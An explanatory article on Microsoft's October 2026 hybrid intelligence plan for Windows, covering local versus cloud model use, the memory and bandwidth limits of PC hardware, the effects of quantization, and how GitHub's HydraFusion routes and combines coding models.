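# Windows hybrid intelligence: how Microsoft plans to split Copilot's work between the PC and the cloud

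## What did Microsoft announce on 7 October 2026, and where did it come from?

Hybrid intelligence is Microsoft's name for running AI work partly on the user's PC and partly in the cloud, with software choosing where each task runs. Microsoft presented it as the future of Windows on 7 October 2026, at an event in San Francisco where its chief executive, Satya Nadella, shared the stage with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Building Windows for hybrid intelligence* (2026), a Microsoft blog post from the same day, describes Windows as a platform where AI agents can run locally "when it makes sense" and reach the cloud when they need to.

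The plan is most ambitious for Copilot, Microsoft's general AI assistant. With the user's permission, Copilot would read files and recent activity on the PC, act on the user's behalf, and use models on the PC itself where those are good enough. None of these abilities was ready on 7 October, and Microsoft gave only a rough date for them. Customers could use a new security feature for AI agents and pre-order some PCs that day.

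### Terms

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as files, programs and the web. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent may query its model many times during one job, and it may move files or change settings. Microsoft's post describes agents that run around the clock, often with nobody watching each step.

Inference means running a trained model to get an answer. Language models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Cloud providers commonly charge by the token, so an agent that works for hours can run up a large bill. A local model does its inference on the user's PC, so no provider charges for the tokens. Frontier models, the most capable available, normally run in the cloud.

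A Copilot+ PC is a Windows PC that meets Microsoft's hardware standard for running AI locally. The standard requires a neural processing unit (NPU), a low-power chip for AI computation.

Microsoft promised hybrid intelligence for both Copilot and GitHub Copilot, on different timetables, and press reports often confuse the two. Copilot is the assistant in Windows and in Microsoft 365, the company's office software. GitHub Copilot is a coding tool from GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary where programmers store and share code. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft shows off new Windows software, revamped for agentic AI*, an article for Fortune, gave "the coding tool GitHub" as an example of a product that runs AI locally, omitting "Copilot" from the name. The technology blogger Quickenden (2026), in *Windows, AI Agents and Hybrid Intelligence*, was unsure which Copilot would hand work to local models,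 and listed several candidates.

### The announcements and their status on the day

The October 2026 event was Microsoft's first for Windows and Surface, its own line of PCs, in well over two years, according to the liveblog *Windows And Surface Event October 2026* (Siegal, 2026). Microsoft presented hardware, as viewers expected, and a good deal of software at very different stages of completion.

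Programmers were due to get hybrid intelligence first. GitHub's HydraFusion system chooses one model or combines several for each coding task. In *Bringing local models and sandboxed tools to Windows and GitHub Copilot* (2026), Patrick Nikoletich of GitHub and Stuart Schaefer of Microsoft promised to extend that choice to the PC. They wrote that by the end of October, GitHub Copilot would decide when a task suits a local model and when it needs the cloud, so that developers would not have to. Local coding would come to PCs with RTX Spark, an Nvidia chip that combines a processor and a graphics unit with shared memory.

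The trade journalist Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, described the same release as an experimental preview of Windows hybrid intelligence, due that month. That date applied to GitHub Copilot. For the new Copilot assistant, Microsoft said only that features would start to roll out "in the coming months".

Those planned features fall into three groups. First, Copilot would use local context, meaning the files, settings and recent activity on the PC that the user lets it read. Second, it would take actions, which Millward lists as organizing files, checking the device for faults, troubleshooting, coding and carrying out workflows. Third, it would run some of this work on local models and use the cloud when necessary. Jacob Andreou, who heads Copilot, gave the example of Copilot gathering the files a person needs for a tax return from various parts of a laptop,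 without contacting the cloud. "Copilot now truly understands your PC," Andreou said, as Herrera reported. Microsoft's own post that day described all of these features in the future tense, so the word "now" was premature.

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), by contrast, had reached general availability, meaning Microsoft offers it to customers as a finished product. MXC confines an agent to the files and networks that a policy allows. Huang, a business partner whose chips were on sale at the same event, told the audience that the next generation of agents would be a "nonstarter" without it.

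Microsoft had already shown its main new PC in *Introducing Surface Laptop Ultra* (2026), a post of 31 May, but didn't give a price or a release date until October. The laptop starts at $2,599, and Siegal found a version with more processor and graphics cores at about $3,700. Asus, Dell, HP, Lenovo and MSI announced RTX Spark machines too. For developers, Microsoft added the Surface RTX Spark Dev Box, a small desktop computer at $5,999. Larger deskside machines, which use Nvidia's DGX Station design, are meant to run models that would otherwise need a data center.

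The table groups the main items by their status on 7 October. It draws on Microsoft's post and two articles by the same journalist, the one cited above and Millward (2026), *Microsoft Touts ‘Hybrid Intelligence,’ Agent Security Push And New AI PCs*.

| Item | Status on 7 October 2026 | Date that Microsoft gave |
|---|---|---|
| MXC on Windows 11 | Generally available | Same day |
| Central management of MXC through Intune, Microsoft's tool for company devices | Planned | "Soon" |
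| GitHub Copilot choosing between PC and cloud, through HydraFusion | Planned, as an experimental preview | By the end of October |
| Copilot using local context, local models and actions on the PC | Planned | "In the coming months" |
| Faster Windows Search with a single list of results | Preview, for volunteers in the Windows Insider test program | Final release undated |
| Copilot inside Windows Search, for users who opt in | Planned, in selected markets | Later in 2026 |
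| Surface Laptop Ultra and other RTX Spark PCs | Open for pre-order | Shipping from 16 October |
| Surface RTX Spark Dev Box | Open for pre-order, US only | November |
| DGX Station machines with Windows | Planned | Later in 2026 |

### From Copilot+ PCs to the September redesign

Microsoft introduced Copilot+ PCs in 2024, on the idea that an AI chip would give people a reason to buy a new computer. For a long time, it gave buyers little to do with the chip. Bowden (2026), in *Windows 11's Hybrid Intelligence features will breathe new life into Copilot+ PCs*, described "a period of stagnation" before the October announcements. While covering the event with Siegal, Nichols deCourville found it "super surprising" that Microsoft mentioned Copilot+ at all. Siegal replied that the company was evidently not ready to drop the brand.

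These are reporters' impressions, and Microsoft has figures that suggest otherwise. Pavan Davuluri, the executive in charge of Windows and devices, said at the event that Copilot+ PCs make up over 40 percent of the laptops being built for business, or tens of millions of machines a year. Davuluri also reported more than 2 trillion local inferences a month, in features such as search, imaging and video calls. Both accounts can be true, because a company that replaces its old laptops may get an NPU whether or not it wanted one, and an NPU that improves the picture in a video call adds to the inference count without its owner noticing. The figures show that the hardware has spread, but not that people chose it for the AI.

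The idea of Copilot working on a person's own files is also older than the phrase "hybrid intelligence". In *Making every Windows 11 PC an AI PC* (16 October 2025), Microsoft announced a test version of Copilot Actions for local files. Copilot Actions had begun that May as a way to do errands on the web, such as booking a restaurant table or ordering groceries. The new version was meant to sort holiday photos or pull information out of a PDF on the PC. Microsoft labeled it experimental and limited it to Windows Insiders. In the same post, Microsoft assured users that a separate feature, a search for apps, files and settings, gave Copilot no access to their content, but a year later it was promoting such access, with permission, as a selling point.

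In November 2025 Davuluri published a post that described Windows as an "agentic OS", an operating system for agents, and customers reacted badly. The journalist Mary Jo Foley returned to the episode in an interview with him in September 2026. In *Microsoft 2.5*, Foley (2026) described Davuluri as by then promising better quality and reliability in Windows while still rebuilding the system so that agents could work on it alongside people. Herrera also recalls many user complaints about an older grievance, Copilot's constant presence in Windows.

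After the backlash, Microsoft kept much the same plan but described it in softer terms than "agentic OS". On 18 November 2025, at its Ignite conference for business customers, the company said that Windows was becoming "the canvas for AI". The phrase appears in both Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) and Kinnestrand's post for IT departments, *Evolving Windows* (2025). Kinnestrand promised agent-like functions within the operating system, more Microsoft 365 Copilot tools on Windows, and further features that depend on Copilot+ hardware.

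The other half of the idea came from Build, Microsoft's yearly developer conference, in June 2026. *Build 2026* (2026), Microsoft's post on the Windows news there, presented Windows as a trusted platform for development, and Nadella's keynote dealt with joining AI in the cloud to AI on the device. *Surface for Business devices now available with Snapdragon X2 Series platforms*, a Microsoft post about new laptops, cites that keynote and calls the sales pitch "unmetered intelligence". Cloud AI costs a company more as its staff use it more, but Microsoft argues that running models on PCs the company already owns makes the cost predictable. Davuluri used the same phrase, "unmetered intelligence", on stage in October.

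Paul Thurrott, a longtime writer on Windows, also noticed the shift. He spent much of a weekend watching recordings of the Build sessions, then wrote *Hybrid AI Agents, Orchestration, and the Real Reason Microsoft is Fixing Windows*, whose title links the repair work on Windows 11 to agents. On that reading, Davuluri's promise of reliability and the plan for agents are one project, because an agent that works unattended for hours needs a system that stays up.

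The last change was to Copilot itself, which Microsoft rebuilt in September 2026 around three parts: Home, Code and Autopilot. Rubino (2026), in *The AI built for work*, called this a strategic reset toward a single, simpler and more capable assistant. Herrera describes the new app as a central place to chat with AI, get help with tasks and write code, and says Microsoft wants to stop burdening customers with numerous Copilots. The name Code, however, does not make the assistant easier to tell apart from GitHub Copilot, which is a separate product. The app was only weeks old when Andreou announced on stage in October that it would connect to the PC it runs on.

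### Microsoft's reasons

Microsoft cites cost more often than any other reason. Local models will help users' tokens "go further", according to Microsoft's post, because work that stays on the PC doesn't use up a cloud allowance. In the tax example, Andreou claimed that finding the files without the cloud would be both cheaper and faster.

Privacy and offline use come up less often, but they matter to the businesses that Microsoft most wants to reach. Quickenden expects Copilot to hand work to local models when "cost or privacy matter more", and lists organizations' concerns about cloud-only AI, including legal compliance, delays, and control over where their data goes. Microsoft demonstrated offline use by running a coding model with 137 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, on a machine in Airplane mode.

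Nadella also made the broader argument that a model on its own "doesn't do much for anything". He told the audience that it needs memory outside the model and a harness, the software that supplies several models with context and carries out their actions. If he is right, a company can hold a strong position in AI without having the best model, provided it owns a platform that connects models, files and programs, as Microsoft does with Windows.

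The argument suits Microsoft's circumstances, as Herrera describes them. Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI and saw the importance of generative AI early, but the alliance has since weakened. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now lead in the most advanced language models, and Meta has its own personal assistant. Microsoft is still looking for its place in the market. It runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, so it earns money from the data centers that would lose some work to local models. According to Herrera, Microsoft is betting that a strong presence at every level, from the cloud through the operating system to the laptop, will give it an edge as businesses change how they work.

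Microsoft is now mainly targeting business customers, after an earlier attempt to make Copilot a general consumer product. It is also using the new Surface Laptop Ultra to go after Apple's professional users. Millward reports that, until 23 November, buyers of the laptop could get up to $1,000 back by trading in a MacBook Pro.

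## Which AI models can run on a PC, and what hardware do they need?

A PC can run an AI model only if the model fits in its memory, and the speed of that memory largely determines how fast the answer appears. Most laptops have room for small models that summarize a page or choose between a few tools. But the 137-billion-parameter coding model that Microsoft demonstrated in Airplane mode takes more than 50 GB even after heavy compression, over three times the 16 GB in a basic Copilot+ PC.

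### Memory for the model itself

To run a model, the chip needs its parameters, also called weights, within reach. Their size follows from a short formula:

bytes of memory = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, Microsoft's coding model, has 138 billion parameters according to the *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash model card* (2026). At 16 bits it needs 276 GB of memory, but RTX Spark PCs have at most 128 GB. At 3 bits per parameter it needs about 52 GB, 81 percent less.

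Microsoft's engineers report nearly the same figures. *Advancing the Quality-Efficiency Frontier for Coding AI on Windows PCs* (Vijayan, 2026) gives 276 GB before compression and 53 GB after, consistent with the "about 80 percent" reduction that Millward reports from the October event.

The model in the Airplane-mode demonstration was almost certainly this one. Quickenden gives its size but not its name. The other large models that Microsoft announced for local use that day have over 70 billion and 284 billion parameters, so neither fits. The difference between 137 and 138 billion is probably rounding and barely changes the memory needed. At 16 bits each, 137 billion parameters need 274 GB, and at 3 bits they need about 51 GB.

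The table applies the formula to the models Microsoft has announced for Windows, and to the largest model size it promises for DGX Station. It covers only the weights.

| Model | Parameters | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aion 1.0 Plan | 14 billion | 28 GB | 7 GB | 5 GB | 3.5 GB |
| Nemotron | over 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | 26 GB | 17.5 GB |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 138 billion | 276 GB | 69 GB | 52 GB | 35 GB |
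| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 568 GB | 142 GB | 107 GB | 71 GB |
| Largest model for DGX Station | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | 375 GB | 250 GB |

Nemotron is Nvidia's family of models. Microsoft promises a 2-bit version that uses just over 20 GB, slightly more than the 17.5 GB in the table. That is unsurprising, because compressed models usually keep some parts at higher precision, and "over 70 billion" parameters could mean somewhat more than 70 billion.

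DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model with freely downloadable weights, is a much tighter fit. At 4 bits it is too big for any RTX Spark PC, and at 3 bits it would leave about 21 GB of memory for Windows and everything else. Microsoft plans to optimize it for RTX Spark, which implies using 3 bits or fewer. Nvidia suggests a DGX Station for DeepSeek V4 Flash. For Inkling-Small, which is nearly the same size, it suggests either one DGX Station or two DGX Sparks, small developer machines with 128 GB each.

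### Memory for long inputs

The weights are not the whole bill. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each new token it refers back to the text so far. To avoid repeating the same calculations, the software stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token at every layer of the model. This store is the key-value cache, or KV cache, and it grows with the length of the text:

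bytes of cache = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

Heads are parallel units within a layer that process earlier text. Qwen3-Coder 30B, a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 48 layers with 4 key-value heads of 128 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, the cache takes about 98 KB per token. A short question uses very little memory, but at the model's limit of 262,144 tokens the cache reaches 26 GB, compared with about 15 GB for the weights at 4 bits.

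A coding agent runs into this memory limit sooner than a chatbot, because it reads whole files and keeps the results of its earlier steps. The blogger El Bruno (2026) describes a typical failure in *Local AI in GitHub Copilot*. He tried to run the compressed MAI-Code-1.1-Flash on a machine with hundreds of gigabytes of ordinary memory and four graphics cards, each with 16 GB of memory. The weights took up 52 of the cards' 64 GB. GitHub Copilot had set the context size, the amount of text the model can handle at once, to the full 262,145 tokens, and the program stopped with an error while reserving space for the cache. The model ran once he reduced the context size.

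El Bruno's machine had plenty of memory, but it was split between the processor and the graphics unit. RTX Spark PCs avoid that problem because the two share a single pool, but the pool can still fill up. In *Step-3.5-Flash on Single Spark with 256k context*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user describes running a 196-billion-parameter model on a DGX Spark with its full context. Even with the cache compressed to 8 bits per number, it took 125.5 of the 128 GB. A laptop also running a browser and an office suite could not spare that much.

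This explains why Microsoft's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* (2026) recommends more than 120 GB of memory for a model whose weights take 53 GB. The company promises the full context of 256,000 tokens on such a PC, and the remaining memory has to hold the cache, Windows and the developer's own programs.

### Why some large models run faster than small ones

For every token it writes, the chip has to read the weights it is using from memory. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read per second, therefore sets a ceiling on speed:

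tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The DGX Spark has a memory bandwidth of 273 GB per second, according to Nvidia. The RTX Spark's is probably a little higher. ClawBeat's *NVIDIA's RTX Spark is good for Windows* (2026), a summary of an Engadget article, gives its memory speed as 9,400 megabits per second. That works out to about 300 GB per second if the memory connection is 256 bits wide, as on the DGX Spark.

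At that rate, a chip that read all 52 GB of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash for each token would write fewer than six tokens a second, which would be painfully slow for an agent. But the model is a mixture of experts, which means its layers contain many separate groups of weights, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Only 5 billion of the 138 billion parameters are active at a time. At 3 bits each, these take up less than 2 GB, which raises the ceiling to about 160 tokens a second.

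Vijayan measured a median of 51 tokens a second on RTX Spark with 120,000 tokens of input. This is below the ceiling partly because the chip must read the cache as well as the weights. Microsoft also uses speculative decoding, in which a quick method predicts several tokens and the large model checks them together, so one pass over the weights can produce more than one token.

MAI-Code-1.1-Flash used an average of 17,000 tokens per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. At 51 tokens a second, generating that many would take five and a half minutes, not counting time spent reading files and running tools.

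Parameter counts alone are a poor guide to speed. In *Qwen3-Coder 30B on a Surface Laptop Ultra*, Wiggers (2026) got 90.9 tokens a second on short code replies from a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Qwen3.8 27B has slightly fewer parameters in total but reached at most 19.8 tokens a second in StorageReview's tests of several small desktops, which Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) summarizes. That is about the speed to expect from a model that uses all its weights for every token. At 4 bits each, 27 billion parameters take 13.5 GB, so a memory bandwidth of 300 GB per second allows about 22 tokens a second.

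Running several agents at once on a PC increases the total output but slows each agent. An RTX Spark desktop from Asus handling eight requests at once produced 40 tokens a second in total, the best result in the comparison, but only five for each agent. The total rises because the chip can read a weight once and use it for several requests.

Chipmakers prefer to advertise computing speed. According to Rastogi (2026), in Nvidia's *Thin, Light and Built for Everything*, RTX Spark reaches up to 1 petaflop (a million billion calculations a second) with 4-bit numbers. Computing speed matters most while the model reads a long prompt, because it can process many input tokens in parallel. Once the model starts to write, memory usually limits its speed. Software can also recover some lost speed. In Microsoft's *Qwen3.8-27B on a Lenovo laptop* (2026), an update to the program that runs the model gave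 14 percent more writing steps per second on the same PC.

### What compression costs in quality

Quantization saves memory by rounding a model's weights. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, a 3-bit number eight, and a 2-bit number four. The software divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scale for each block and a short code for each weight. To run the model, it multiplies each code by its block's scale to approximate the original weight.

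Suppose the weights in one block lie between −0.35 and 0.35. Three bits allow eight evenly spaced values, 0.1 apart, so a weight of 0.22 becomes 0.25. Two bits allow four values about 0.23 apart, so the same weight becomes 0.12, about half its original value. Each bit removed roughly doubles the gap between neighboring values, so going from 3 bits to 2 adds more error than going from 4 to 3.

Two methods limit the harm. Mixed precision gives the most sensitive parts of the model more bits. Calibration runs sample text through the model to find the rounding that changes its output least. Microsoft uses both for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, and Vijayan cautions that "smaller is not automatically better". However, 53 GB divided among 138 billion parameters averages 3.07 bits each, so the great majority of the weights must have about 3 bits or fewer.

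MiMo-V2.5-Pro showed little or no loss at 4 bits compared with 8, according to scores listed by FriendliAI, a company that runs models for customers. The 4-bit version compresses only the experts, and its developers trained the model to tolerate the rounding. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the score fell from 48 to 47 with tools and from 34 to 33 without them. On Claw-Eval, a test of agents, it rose from 63.8 to 67.8. Rounding is unlikely to have improved the model, so the four-point gain is probably noise, and the one-point losses could be too.

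These results do not carry over to 3 bits, let alone to the 2-bit Nemotron. In its October announcement, Microsoft claims that its 3-bit coding model's performance is "comparable" to full precision on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but it gives no scores. The uncompressed model's pass rates are 62.9 percent on Terminal-Bench and 72.6 percent on SWE-Bench, and "comparable" could mean half a point lower or five points lower. The difference matters for agents because their tasks take many steps. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 50 steps without an error in about 61 percent of attempts. At 98 percent per step, that falls to 36 percent.

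The compression method can matter as much as the number of bits. The user who fitted Step-3.5-Flash onto a DGX Spark chose a volunteer's 4-bit version that is smaller than the developer's official one and predicts text better. In another forum thread, *(MiaAI_lab) New Qwen3.8-Flash-Next NVFP4 recipe for 1× DGX Spark*, one user praised the speed of a 4-bit version but found that compression had "degraded model quite a lot", and went back to a different recipe for the same model. A second user was also disappointed with the quality. These reports are anecdotal, but benchmark averages can hide this kind of problem.

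### Three classes of Windows PC

Ordinary Copilot+ PCs make up the first class and by far the largest. Microsoft's 2024 standard requires 16 GB of memory and an NPU that can do 40 trillion operations a second. The NPU suits features that run all day, but it does not add memory. At Build in June, Microsoft announced two small models of its own to run on the device. One of them, Aion 1.0 Instruct, summarizes and rewrites text and identifies what a user is asking for. It is smaller and faster than the language model already in Windows.

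Aion 1.0 Plan matters more for agents. It can reason about a request, call tools, manage files and direct other agents. Microsoft intends to include it in Windows on "capable devices", but did not say in the announcement which devices qualify. At 4 bits, its 14 billion parameters would take 7 GB, nearly half the memory of a 16 GB laptop, so the cheapest Copilot+ PCs may well not get it. Its 32,000-token context holds about 24,000 English words, which is enough to sort a folder or read a long report, but an eighth of what MAI-Code-1.1-Flash can handle.

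An NPU is not always necessary. Microsoft is extending some of its local AI functions, including speech recognition and a tool that sharpens video, to ordinary processors and graphics cards.

RTX Spark PCs are the second class, and their specifications vary. Nvidia offers one version of the chip with 20 processor cores, 6,144 graphics cores and up to 128 GB of memory, and another with 18 processor cores, 5,120 graphics cores and up to 64 GB. Both are rated at 45 to 80 watts. Microsoft advertises that the Surface Laptop Ultra can run models of more than 120 billion parameters, but this requires the 128 GB configuration. On a 64 GB machine, the weights of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash would leave 11 GB for the cache, Windows and every other program. A model like Qwen3.8 27B is more realistic there, and the Microsoft employee who tested it on a 64 GB Lenovo laptop called it practical. Memory should be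 the first consideration when choosing a PC because, as Nikoletich and Schaefer put it, local inference "starts with a memory budget".

The third class, DGX Station, has two kinds of memory. Nvidia lists 252 GB attached to the graphics chip, with a bandwidth of 7.1 TB per second, and 496 GB attached to the processor, at 396 GB per second. The graphics chip's memory is about 26 times as fast as the memory of a DGX Spark. At 4 bits per parameter, it has room for roughly 500 billion parameters, though the cache takes up some of that space.

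Microsoft promises support for models of up to 1 trillion parameters, which would need 500 GB at 4 bits per parameter. They fit only if about half the weights sit in the slower memory. In *Nvidia GB300 Specs*, the hardware seller pi3g warns that this reduces speed but still reports usable results. A version of Kimi with 1.1 trillion parameters produced 40 to 50 tokens a second in total, and a Nemotron model with 550 billion produced about 35 for a single request. Nvidia's specifications currently list only Ubuntu, a version of Linux, as the operating system.

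### Do these PCs offer last year's frontier?

The published scores support a more modest claim than Microsoft makes for AI on local machines. According to Millward, Microsoft says RTX Spark PCs bring users last year's frontier capabilities and DGX Station brings last quarter's. Its 7 October blog post also promises "frontier-class capabilities" on local PCs. If Microsoft is right, a company could do on its own machines nearly everything it paid a cloud provider for a year ago.

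Microsoft compared MAI-Code-1.1-Flash with Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, two small, inexpensive models that were not at the frontier when they were released. Microsoft's model won on both of the main coding tests, though it beat GPT-5.4 mini by only about two points on Terminal-Bench. It lost to Haiku 4.5 on the hardest level of Vision2Web, a test of building websites from images. Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, so the comparison shows that Microsoft's model, before compression, beats a small model from the previous year on the main coding tests.

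Other downloadable models compare better with cloud models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of fixing bugs in real software, Step 3.7 Flash scored 56.26 percent, DeepSeek V4 Flash 55.6 percent and Google's Gemini Flash 3.5 55.1 percent, according to AI Productivity's *StepFun's 3.7 Flash Beats Gemini and DeepSeek on Coding Benchmarks*. Step 3.7 Flash has 196 billion parameters and can run in 128 GB, so on this test a model that fits on a high-end PC matches a recent cloud model. But Flash is Google's fast, cheaper line, not its most capable. Developers also tend to publish scores for the version they release, and a 128 GB PC can only run these models in compressed form, at about 4 bits per parameter for Step 3.7 Flash and 3 or fewer for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which may lower their scores.

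The claim for DGX Station is harder to support. It has enough memory for very large models, and pi3g's figures show that they run at a reasonable speed, but neither is evidence of how good their answers are. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't let customers download their best models, so a PC can run only the best model that its developer makes available for download. Whether that model matches last quarter's frontier depends on how closely the developers of downloadable models keep up with those three companies, and better hardware can't change that.

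Microsoft is more careful when it addresses programmers. At Build it said that "frontier models tackle frontier problems, while everything else runs locally", and it presents the local MAI-Code-1.1-Flash as a complement to cloud models, which handle tasks that need more capability. A fair test of the slogan would compare the compressed models on these PCs with the best cloud models of October 2025, on both long and short jobs. It should also measure more than pass rates. One forum user who ran two downloadable models on a pair of DGX Sparks stopped using Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, reporting that it wrote twice as much code as DeepSeek's model and introduced three times as many security flaws.

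## How does HydraFusion choose and combine models?

A local model can handle only some coding tasks, so Microsoft plans to use HydraFusion to route GitHub Copilot's requests, which means deciding which model, on which machine, handles each one. When GitHub released HydraFusion on 4 September 2026, the system chose only among cloud models. GitHub's launch post, *Project HydraFusion* (2026), described it as part of a larger plan for routing between local and cloud models.

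A developer selects HydraFusion from the list of models as if it were a single model. It then picks from several companies' models and may have two of them work on the same task in turn. The first version was a research preview for GitHub Copilot CLI, which programmers use by typing commands in a terminal. Mitchell (2026), in *GitHub launches HydraFusion preview for Copilot coding*, reports that developers accessed it through an experimental setting.

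GitHub Copilot already had an Auto option, which picks one model for each request. According to GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection*, Auto considers which models are available and working properly, and estimates how complex the task is. HydraFusion also decides how many models should work on the task, and in what order.

### Three workflows

In HydraFusion's simplest workflow, called single, one model does the whole job, reading files, editing code and running tools like any other coding agent. This is the quickest option when the chosen model is good enough.

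In a cascade, an efficient model that is cheap to run drafts a solution, and a quality gate checks it. If the draft passes, the developer receives it. If it fails, a stronger, more expensive model takes over. In *Route and orchestrate models with GitHub Copilot Fusion*, an October post about HydraFusion's successor, GitHub (2026) shows a "judge" model acting as the gate. The stronger model starts over instead of fixing the rejected draft, so the money spent on that draft is lost.

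In the critique workflow, one model drafts a result, a model from a different family reviews it, and the first model revises its work once. A family is a developer's line of related models, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. Related models may well miss the same mistakes, which is a good reason to use a critic from another family. The critic can't edit the code, and it has no tools to run the program's tests, so it has to find mistakes by reading. In the October version, the critic can also approve a draft as it stands, which saves the cost of a revision.

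Critique always costs more than using the drafting model alone, so it is worthwhile only if the review improves the result or lets a cheaper model do the drafting. Mario Rodriguez, GitHub's chief product officer, stressed the cheaper drafting. In his view, critique brings a more capable model into the review without the expense of using it at every stage (Franzen, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Fusion mixes models to achieve near-Opus 5.5 coding performance*). Token prices favor this arrangement because a critic reads a lot and writes little. In a price list that Microsoft researchers used in May, output tokens cost about 10 to 24 times as much as input tokens.

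### When a cascade saves money

The average cost of a cascade depends on how often the gate accepts the draft:

expected cost = draft + gate + (1 − acceptance rate) × strong model

Suppose a draft costs 1 unit, the gate 0.2 and the strong model 5, and the gate accepts 70 percent of drafts. The cascade then costs an average of 1 + 0.2 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.7 units per task, 46 percent less than the 5 units it costs to send every task straight to the strong model.

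A cascade loses money when too many of its drafts are rejected. It breaks even when the acceptance rate equals the combined cost of the draft and gate divided by the cost of the strong model, which is 1.2 ÷ 5, or 24 percent, in this example. On a batch of hard tasks where only 10 percent of drafts pass, the average cost rises to 5.7 units, compared with 5 for the strong model alone. If the draft costs 3 units instead of 1, the break-even point rises to 64 percent, and a 70 percent acceptance rate saves only 6 percent. HydraFusion therefore has to assess each task before starting it and send the task straight to the strong model if a cheap model will almost certainly fail.

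The gate can also be wrong, so cost is not the only concern. In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, the cheap model solves 60, and the strong model would solve the same 60 plus 20 more. The table shows how different gates would perform on these tasks at the same prices as before.

| Gate | Drafts accepted | Average cost per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cascade, strong model only | none | 5.0 | 80 |
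| Accepts all 60 good drafts and no bad ones | 60 | 3.2 | 80 |
| Accepts all 60 good drafts and 10 bad ones | 70 | 2.7 | 75 |
| Accepts all 60 good drafts and 30 bad ones | 90 | 1.7 | 65 |
| Accepts 30 good drafts and no bad ones | 30 | 4.7 | 80 |

(The table assumes that the strong model would have solved half of the tasks with bad drafts that the gate lets through.)

A gate that is too strict wastes money. One that is too lax saves the most money but lowers quality, so cost figures mean little without quality figures.

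In this example the cascade can at best equal the strong model. A real system can do better if the cheap model solves some tasks that the strong one gets wrong, and there is evidence that this happens. *HyDRA* (Garg, Singha Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-Bench Verified. The best model solved 371 tasks, while 431 were solved by at least one of the five. Some of the extra 60 are probably luck, since a model that fails once may succeed on a second try. Still, a system that always picked the right model for each task would have done a good deal better than the best model alone.

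A cascade also adds delay when the gate rejects a draft, because the strong model starts only after the cheap model and the gate have finished. Garg and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, list this delay and the discarded work as drawbacks of cascades in general. Their router avoids both by choosing one model in advance.

### The capability scores

HydraFusion scores each request on how much reasoning, code generation, debugging and tool use it needs. Renaming a variable throughout a project needs little reasoning, while fixing a program that crashes only occasionally may need a lot of debugging and very little new code. GitHub says the system looks for the most efficient workflow that meets its quality bar. The launch post does not explain how HydraFusion calculates the scores.

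The HyDRA paper, published in May, describes in detail a router that uses the same four abilities. That router runs Auto in the chat panel of Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. Garg and Singha Roy are also on the HydraFusion team, but GitHub has not said whether HydraFusion uses the same predictor, so the details below are certain only for Auto.

Auto's router passes each message through a small language model with 149 million parameters, which produces a score between 0 and 1 for each ability. To train it, the researchers collected about 50,000 requests from GitHub Copilot users who had agreed to share their data. A cheap model and a strong model answered each request, and a third model graded both answers on each ability. The larger the strong model's lead, the higher the score. If both did equally well at debugging, the request got a debugging score of zero, however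 difficult it looked, because using the strong model had no benefit.

The router then compares these needs with a profile of each available model. For every ability it calculates how far the model falls short, multiplies that by a weight, and adds up the results:

shortfall = sum of weight × max(0, score needed − model's score)

HydraFusion sends each request to the cheapest model whose shortfall stays within a set tolerance. Suppose a task needs 0.6 in reasoning, 0.7 in debugging, and very little else. If both weights are 1, a cheap model that scores 0.5 and 0.4 falls short by 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, while a mid-priced model that scores 0.6 and 0.6 falls short by 0.1. With a tolerance of 0.15, the mid-priced model gets the task, even if a more expensive one has no shortfall. Excellent code generation would not help the cheap model, because a surplus in one ability can't make up for a deficit in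 another. The operator can send more work to cheap models by raising the tolerance, without retraining anything.

This design has weaknesses that matter for agents. The predictor reads at most 512 tokens of the current message, along with simple facts such as whether it contains code. It does not receive the project's files or the earlier conversation, so it has little information for assessing a question like "why does this test fail". When Garg and colleagues examined the 50 cases where routing hurt quality most, 40 percent involved an unclear request and 35 percent a task that was harder than it looked. The scores for tool use, which the router weights most heavily, also showed almost no agreement with human ratings. The researchers argue that their calibration compensates for most of this error, and the router did hold up on SWE-Bench Verified. But agents use tools constantly, so scores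 that agree more closely with human ratings would be better.

### How GitHub set the routing policy

HydraFusion needs a policy, a set of rules that turns the four scores into a choice of workflow and models. One rule might call for a critique whenever the debugging score exceeds 0.6. Ten possible cutoffs for each of the four scores give 10,000 combinations, not counting the choice of models, and testing one policy means running many long coding tasks.

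GitHub used beam search to find a policy without trying every possible one. Beam search builds a solution in steps, keeping only the most promising candidates after each step. With a beam of five, it would extend each of the five best policies in every permitted way, test the results, keep the new best five, and repeat. GitHub compared every candidate with a fixed baseline on quality, cost and the ways it failed. The launch post calls the result "the optimal decision policy", which is too strong because beam search can drop a policy that looks poor early on but would have led to the best one.

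### Running several models safely

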